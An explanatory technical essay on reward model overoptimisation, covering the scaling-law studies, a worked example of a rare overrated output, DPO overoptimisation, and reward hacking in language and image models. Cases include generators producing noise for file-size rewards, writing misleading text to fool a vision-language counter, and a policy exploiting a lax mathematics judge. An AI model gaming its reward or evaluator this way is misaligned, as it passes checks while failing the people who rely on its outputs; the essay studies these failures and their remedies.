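Online training benefits from a reward model that can score outputs nobody compared. But some of those scores will be wrong, and training then favours outputs that people would dislike. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that as optimisation pushed a reward model's score up, true quality rose at first and later fell, which is called overoptimisation. Reward-weighted training on a fixed dataset is less exposed because it never uses the reward model's scores for outputs outside the dataset. This also means it can't use the reward model to find better outputs outside the dataset. It can still favour overrated outputs inside it.

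### A large model in place of the human

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality, because collecting human judgements at every stage of training would cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score, which the optimisation never used.

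They optimised with online reinforcement learning, using PPO without a KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n selection, which draws n responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, but it resembles reward-weighted training on a fixed dataset because it can only choose from outputs the starting model has already produced. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

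Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

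Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several. The one for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, since they proposed it from data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With larger proxies, the decline began later and was less severe. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

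Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. More importantly for fixed-data training, best-of-n still overoptimised even though it only chooses among the starting model's own outputs.

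Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline on their own. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 4 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 2 points above average on the gold model. The proxy overestimates these responses, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving answers.

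Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score followed the same curve as before, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. This result may depend on the training settings.

### Measurements since 2022

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They analysed a simplified model in which each response's gold reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

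σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, a larger K no longer raises the ceiling, and the extra freedom may only allow more exploitation. The ceiling rises very slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

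They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, curves in √(log M) and log M explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

Aouad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they applied exponential weights to a fixed pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. These weights give the target distribution of a reward-weighted fit, but the team computed it directly and did not train a policy.

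The same divergence appears when language models act as judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges of 1.7 billion parameters with a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies trained with them earned ever higher scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell very low. When the smaller judges did reason first, the gold score peaked higher but still fell as training continued, though by less.

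A gold judge can be wrong too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that comparing the two judges' scores is still informative, because a constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve and couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. That argument doesn't rule out a bias that grows as the policy changes.

### Two reward models that train the same policy

Reward-weighted likelihood training on a fixed dataset maximises

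L = Σ w(r(xᵢ)) log p(xᵢ), summed over the samples x₁ to xₙ.

This formula depends on the reward function only through the n scores r(x₁) to r(xₙ). If a second reward function, r′, gives every sample in the dataset the same score as r, the weights are the same, so L has the same value for every p. Training with r or r′ from the same starting parameters and with the same random seed therefore produces exactly the same model, however much r and r′ differ on outputs outside the dataset. This also holds with negative weights or a baseline, as long as the trainer computes them from the scores in the dataset.

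Expected reward behaves differently. The two reward functions give objectives that differ by

J′(p) − J(p) = Σ p(x)(r′(x) − r(x)).

Every sample in the dataset contributes zero to this sum, so the difference comes from outputs outside the dataset. The difference may be tiny at first, because the model rarely produces the outputs on which r and r′ disagree. But if r′ overrates some of those outputs, maximising J′ makes them more common.

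We can show this by adding a fourth output, D, to the running example. A, B and C still have probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model correctly gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 3. D has a probability of one in a million and a true value of 0, but the reward model gives it 10.

A set of 20,000 samples contains D about 2% of the time. If D is not in the set, the exact reward-weighted fit gives it zero probability, whatever its reward. The optimum of online training with a KL penalty of strength β is q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, which gives D positive probability even if it has never been sampled.

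| β | Probability of D at the online optimum | Reward model's average score | True average reward | True reward of an exponential-weight fit without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.05 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 3.64 | 2.15 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 9.42 | 0.23 | 2.86 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward at the online optimum rises and then falls below the starting model's 0.6, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. Here, a single error on a very rare output produces the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured. The fit without D keeps improving.

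In the 2% of cases where the fixed dataset contains a D, however, a model trained on it can do worse than the online optimum. One D among 20,000 samples is fifty times its true frequency. The exponential weights then give D 24% of the fitted model's probability with β = 1, and 99.8% with β = 0.5. Using the reward itself as the weight would give D only 0.08%. Steep weights thus make a fixed-data method very sensitive to a single overrated sample.

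A KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model's errors are large enough. Moving 1% of the model's probability to output D produces a KL divergence of only 0.08. For an output with a starting probability of one in a billion, the same shift produces 0.15, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. If the largest errors grow faster than this divergence as outputs become rarer, a policy can get an enormous score while staying close to the starting model.

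Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not. Capping the scores also limits the damage, as the bounded-score example in the previous section showed.

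### Where a fixed dataset still fails

The agreement argument does not cover errors on the samples. A reward-model flaw that affects 1% of the starting model's outputs will affect about 200 of 20,000 samples, and reward weighting will favour all of them. The best-of-n results show that this can be serious when selection is strong.

A network can also generalise beyond its dataset. If the best-scored images are a little too colourful, a model fitted to them may produce images more colourful than any in the dataset. This can happen even if the reward model would give the new images low scores, because training does not use those scores.

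Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found signs of similar behaviour with response length. They trained models on preference pairs and measured how well length alone predicted the implicit rewards of responses to new prompts. Length was a better predictor for small models and under tighter limits on KL divergence. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

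Rafailov and colleagues found that training on fixed comparisons can overoptimise even without a separate reward model. They used DPO, IPO and the related SLiC loss to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. Under weak KL constraints, the best results often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

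According to Rafailov and colleagues, the decline occurs because these losses constrain only the difference between two responses. A model can therefore fit the comparisons while mostly producing responses that nobody compared.

They also trained a small network on one preference between two sequences of actions. All three losses moved substantial probability from both sequences in the data to sequences outside it. This differs from exploiting a reward model, because the sequences outside the data gained probability without being scored. Reward-weighted training with non-negative weights does not push probability away from the data in this way.

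### Repeated sampling and the flaws it can reach

When reward-weighted training draws new samples between fits, the agreement argument applies only to one round at a time. Suppose the colour intensity of images initially follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People like more colour up to an intensity of 3 and dislike it beyond that, but the reward model's score keeps rising with intensity. The most colourful of 20,000 images will have an intensity of about 4, so no weighting of this set can favour an intensity of 5.

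With intensity as the reward and exponential weights at β = 1, an exact fit raises the mean intensity by 1. If each fitted model generates the next dataset, the mean is 5 after five rounds. Typical images are then worse than those from two rounds earlier. They are also more colourful than any in the first dataset, even though each round used only scores for images in its own dataset.

Online training can easily exploit a flaw like this because each small step in the wrong direction earns a higher score. No such series of steps leads to output D. If D's probability stays at one in a million, a run that draws 50,000 samples has only a 5% chance of producing it. Even if D appears in a batch of 256, one policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises z(D) by about 0.04, making D only about 4% more likely. The online optimum can therefore be terrible even though a real training run would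 probably never reach it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained language models with GRPO, using a judge that accepted any mathematics answer outside the required box. Each run lasted 300 steps, or 76,800 answers. In one run, exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In a run with a different starting policy, only 5 answers took this form and no exploitation followed. The flaw had little effect while the policy almost never produced answers that triggered it.

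The limits that protect against false improvements also block real ones. If D's true value were 10, the online optimum at β = 0.5 would have a true reward of 9.4, while a fit to a dataset without D would still reach only 2.86, because that dataset contains no information about D's true value. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analysed, comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared, so moving probability to those responses gains nothing on average. Real reward models do generalise, which is why Fan and colleagues listed scoring new samples as one advantage of online training.

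### Exploited image rewards

When Black and colleagues used DDPO to reward Stable Diffusion for large file sizes, the model eventually produced noise instead of recognisable pictures. The reward measured file size correctly, since noise is hard to compress, but it did not require the output to be a picture.

The other example involves an error in the reward model. Black and colleagues prompted a generator for a given number of animals and used a vision-language model to check the images. The generator learned to write text on the image resembling the number instead of drawing the right number. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and the vision-language model treated the text as evidence of six turtles.

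To look for less obvious exploitation, they trained with ImageReward on the four prompts from the DPOK comparison and checked the images with a separate aesthetic predictor. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. Their model, trained without a KL penalty, still outscored DPOK. In their other experiments, they took the example images from the last version of each model before its outputs deteriorated, which is also a form of early stopping.

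Black and colleagues don't report comparable exploitation by RWR, but RWR never reached DDPO's rewards, so this isn't evidence that RWR is safer. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal reward-model scores, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

More recent online methods show similar failures. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 preference score kept rising during training, but image quality collapsed around step 160 and colours became severely over-saturated. The paper attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation within each group, which makes training react as strongly to a negligible difference in scores as to a large one. In a group of two images that score 0.301 and 0.300, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.4 and 0.2.

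Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B with several rewards. Training with HPS, a human-preference model, made images colourful but less faithful to the prompt. Scenes became simpler and less attractive when the reward came from an object detector or a prompt-matching model. All of these rewards produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies. Combining HPS with the object detector made training steadier but did not remove the distortions.

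To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible defects and the other did not.

| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Defective image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

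HPS was barely better than chance at scoring the defective images lower, and the aesthetic predictor scored them higher more often than not. Training on a fixed dataset wouldn't solve this, because weighting these images by their HPS scores would give many defective ones the larger weight.

### Remedies

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, to the reward. It uses a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic defects, with instructions tuned on about 200 example images. Adding it to HPS training raised the realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Training on HPS alone had already raised the realism score from the original generator's 0.36. Either realism improved on average despite the defects, or the benchmark also misses some of them.

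Another approach is to keep updating the reward model as the generator learns. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward adversarially and matches Flow-GRPO's accuracy of 0.91 at writing text in images. Its images won 85.3% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO's on aesthetics. Training on PickScore still tended to lower image quality, so some bias remained. *Pref-GRPO* compares images in pairs within each group instead of scoring each one separately. This spreads the rewards out more, so small score differences no longer turn into large advantages, and the paper reports no visible collapse during long training.

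Other methods restrict how the policy changes. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes GRPO-Guard, which adjusts the importance ratios so that clipping works better, and GARDO, which varies the strength of its regularisation while encouraging diverse images. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) also covers DDRL, which adds α KL(p_data ‖ p) to the reinforcement learning loss. This term discourages the model from forgetting the data but, like the fixed-set penalty in the DPOK comparison, responds only weakly to new defects.

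The survey also lists GDRO, a fully offline method intended to avoid the amplification of reward errors that occurs in online training. The agreement argument supports this aim for errors on samples outside the dataset, but GDRO would still need better scores to avoid errors on samples inside it.

Collecting new human labels during training can correct the reward model on the kinds of outputs the policy now produces. In the running example, the online optimum at β = 1 produces D about six times in every thousand outputs. People would rate D low, and a reward model retrained on their ratings could stop scoring it highly. Without new labels, drawing new samples would only add outputs that the old reward model could score wrongly.

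Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. If training covers a distance d in k equal parts and the reward model is retrained before each part, every part contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding the k parts gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k),

so retraining adds b d log k to the gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when k becomes too large.

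*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold reward model to test repeated retraining. Overoptimisation decreased with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.
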